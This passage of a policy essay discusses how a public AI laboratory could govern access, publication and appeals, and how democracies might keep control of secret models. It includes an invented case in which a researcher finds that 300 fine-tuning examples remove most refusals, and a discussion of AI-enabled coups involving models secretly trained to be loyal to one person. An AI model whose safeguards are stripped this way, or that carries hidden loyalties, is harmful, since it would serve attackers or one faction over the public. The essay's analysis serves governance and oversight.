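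Smallpox is a closer precedent for restricted access. Since the disease was eradicated, governments have agreed to keep the virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and a World Health Organization committee reviews proposals for research on it. Even so, in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington. Stray copies of an AI model would be harder to eliminate than vials, because finding one copy of a file gives no assurance that it is the last.

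Biosafety levels also don't determine what scientists may publish. In 2011, two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. They worked in high-containment laboratories, but their papers explained which mutations were important for this spread. An American advisory board first recommended removing key details. In March 2012, after the teams had revised the papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. Both appeared in full. The Dutch government separately required one team to obtain an export licence before sending its paper to a journal.

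Nobody had settled before the experiments who would decide whether the papers could be published. LAION's plan has the same gap, because it would open the results of high-risk research to society at large. A public AI laboratory would need to settle this before it approved an experiment, while it could still refuse or redesign the work.

### Who gets time on a public machine

Public research facilities have long chosen among outside users. Astronomers who want to use the James Webb Space Telescope submit proposals to panels of other astronomers, who do not see the applicants' names. In the 2025 round, applicants asked for about nine times as many hours as were available. The telescope's director makes the final choice and can reserve some time for urgent observations, such as those of an exploding star.

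The US Energy Department awards about 60 percent of the time on its largest open supercomputers through a yearly competition called INCITE, which accepts applicants from other countries. Scientific panels judge the research, and computer specialists check whether the project can use such a large machine effectively. Researchers who intend to publish pay nothing. Companies that want to keep their results private can use many of the department's facilities if they pay the full cost.

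Priority for time on the gigafactories is different. When a member state lends EuroHPC some of its time on one, most of that time is expected under the regulation to go to start-ups and small firms for research or innovation. That suits an industrial programme, but an academic who wants to show that a popular model is unsafe has no product to offer and might struggle to get access.

A restricted AI laboratory could copy much of this. Anonymous review would help an unknown researcher compete with a famous one, and reserved time would help in an emergency such as the July attack on Hugging Face, whose staff could not have waited for a yearly competition. But telescope panels rarely have to consider whether an observation could help a criminal, and nobody can do a security check on an anonymous applicant. The laboratory would therefore need two separate reviews, with scientists judging the proposal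 before anyone checked the applicant.

### One application

Suppose a Brazilian computer scientist at a Dutch university applies to a European laboratory that keeps its best model private. She wants to know whether the model can find flaws in infusion pumps, the machines that give hospital patients measured doses of a drug. She also wants to know whether a little fine-tuning would make it write attacks that it normally refuses to write. (The case is invented.)

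She is eligible if the laboratory goes by her employer, because the Netherlands is a member, but not if it goes by her nationality, as the US government did in its June order against Anthropic. Under the gigafactory regulation, eligibility depends on who controls an organisation, so an Amsterdam start-up with a Brazilian owner could need an agreement between EuroHPC and Brazil before it got access.

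European lawmakers have been most cautious about who may help run a gigafactory. The European Parliament wanted to exclude organisations from non-participating countries unless the Commission approved them individually, and a note from the Council of the European Union (2025) describes stronger safeguards against such organisations. A rule based on a visiting researcher's employer is simple and fair, but it reveals little about the researcher. The laboratory could use it to decide who may apply, then check individuals more closely as they ask for more access.

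**May she run the experiment?** A scientific panel likes the proposal. A safety committee, which has outside members as biosafety committees do, divides the proposal into two parts. She may search for flaws in simulated pumps on a machine with no internet connection. She may also fine-tune the model, but the altered copy must stay in the laboratory, and staff will delete it once another researcher has repeated the test.

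The laboratory's managers may have a less respectable reason to object, because her second experiment could show that their safeguards are weak. If they had to name a specific danger every time they refused a request, and say what change would remove it, they would find it harder to hide that motive, though a determined manager could still find a danger to name.

**May she publish?** She finds serious flaws in 9 of 14 pumps, and also finds that 300 training examples are enough to remove most of the model's refusals. The established practice for the flaws is to tell the manufacturers privately and publish after they have had time to repair the pumps, often 90 days, though hospitals may need longer. It is harder to decide whether she should publish the 300 examples. Outsiders cannot use them on the laboratory's model without its weights, but they might work on a model that anyone can download.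 The laboratory could ask her to leave the examples out of her paper and let other approved researchers check them on its machines.

It should not be able to suppress her main conclusion, that a small amount of fine-tuning defeats the safeguards. Governments would need to know this when deciding whether to license the weights to companies, and the conclusion alone gives an attacker very little help.

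The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint describes in detail how a research programme would proceed, from the call for proposals through a three-month trial period to the release of results, but it gives researchers no way to appeal if the laboratory turns them away. CERN's convention places visitors under the authority of the Director-General. This is reasonable for disputes about beam time, but it works poorly when a visitor's complaint is that the director wants to suppress a result.

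An appeal panel would need members from outside the laboratory who had permission to see the secret evidence. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel is similar, and hears from government staff and contractors who have lost their clearance. But job applicants cannot use it, and an outside researcher is in much the same position. The laboratory's panel would also have to work quickly, because a doctoral student with three years of funding can't wait a year for a decision.

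If a member country passed on technology without permission, the Centre would let the laboratory suspend that country's vote, reduce its access or expel it. These penalties might deter a government that valued its future access, but they would do little about weights it had already copied.

### Elected governments with secret models

In a petition on openPetition, LAION argued that a handful of companies should not have sole control of models as powerful as GPT-4, because companies chase short-term profit and leave democratic institutions out of their decisions. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar argument for public control, and Belfield thinks a project that answers to several democracies would be harder to misuse than one run by a company. Public control would also give voters a say, because they can remove a government but not a company's chief executive.

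In practice, voters may have little say over a public laboratory. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) argues that the EU now makes many of its most important decisions about AI through funding and industrial policy, which are much harder to scrutinise than legislation. Parliaments debate laws in public and record the votes, but a consortium agreement or a decision about which models to fund attracts far less attention, and a secret model would attract even less.

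Other writers think the state itself is the danger. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations, including governments, that still had full access to the strongest models. He preferred to keep the technology open so that society could defend itself.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that nobody can seize or keep a country alone. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the president would no longer need their consent. The danger grows if one small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems, or if someone has secretly trained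 those systems to be loyal to a particular person.

A restricted public laboratory could create this kind of exclusive access. Unlike a company with a powerful model, a government also commands the police and the army. The argument is weaker if the laboratory's model is only slightly better than those anyone can download, and stronger if the laboratory holds a legal monopoly, as it would under MAGIC.

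One reply is to share control among countries. If the laboratory's council had to approve each major use, a president would need the agreement of foreign governments as well as his own staff. But the country hosting the computers could still seize them by force. Belfield would put his partnership's computing sites in the United States, where a president could send in troops without winning a vote. CERN's agreements with its host countries protect its independence, but the hosts have had little reason to break them, because a particle accelerator would not help anyone carry out a coup. Several sites in different countries would offer more protection, though they would also give thieves more targets.

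The openness Howard proposes would end exclusive access to the weights, but it would give criminals access too. It would also leave a large difference in power, because a ministry with 100,000 chips can run a model on a scale that no citizen with a laptop could match.

Leaving the models with companies does not prevent state interference either, since the US government made Anthropic switch off two of its models in an evening. Competition gives some protection, because an official who wanted illegal help from AI would have to persuade several companies or do without the models of those that refused, and staff at any of them could warn the public. A single national laboratory would remove that protection.

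Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems, checking models for hidden loyalties, and setting firm rules against helping anyone take power illegally. A public laboratory could adopt all three measures. It could give parliament, the courts' technical advisers and an independent inspector their own accounts on the same model ministers use, and record every use in a log that no single official could erase.

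Those overseers would need computers that the laboratory did not control. When the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners, its staff worked on a computer network that the agency provided. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that agency employees had improperly gained access to the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff.
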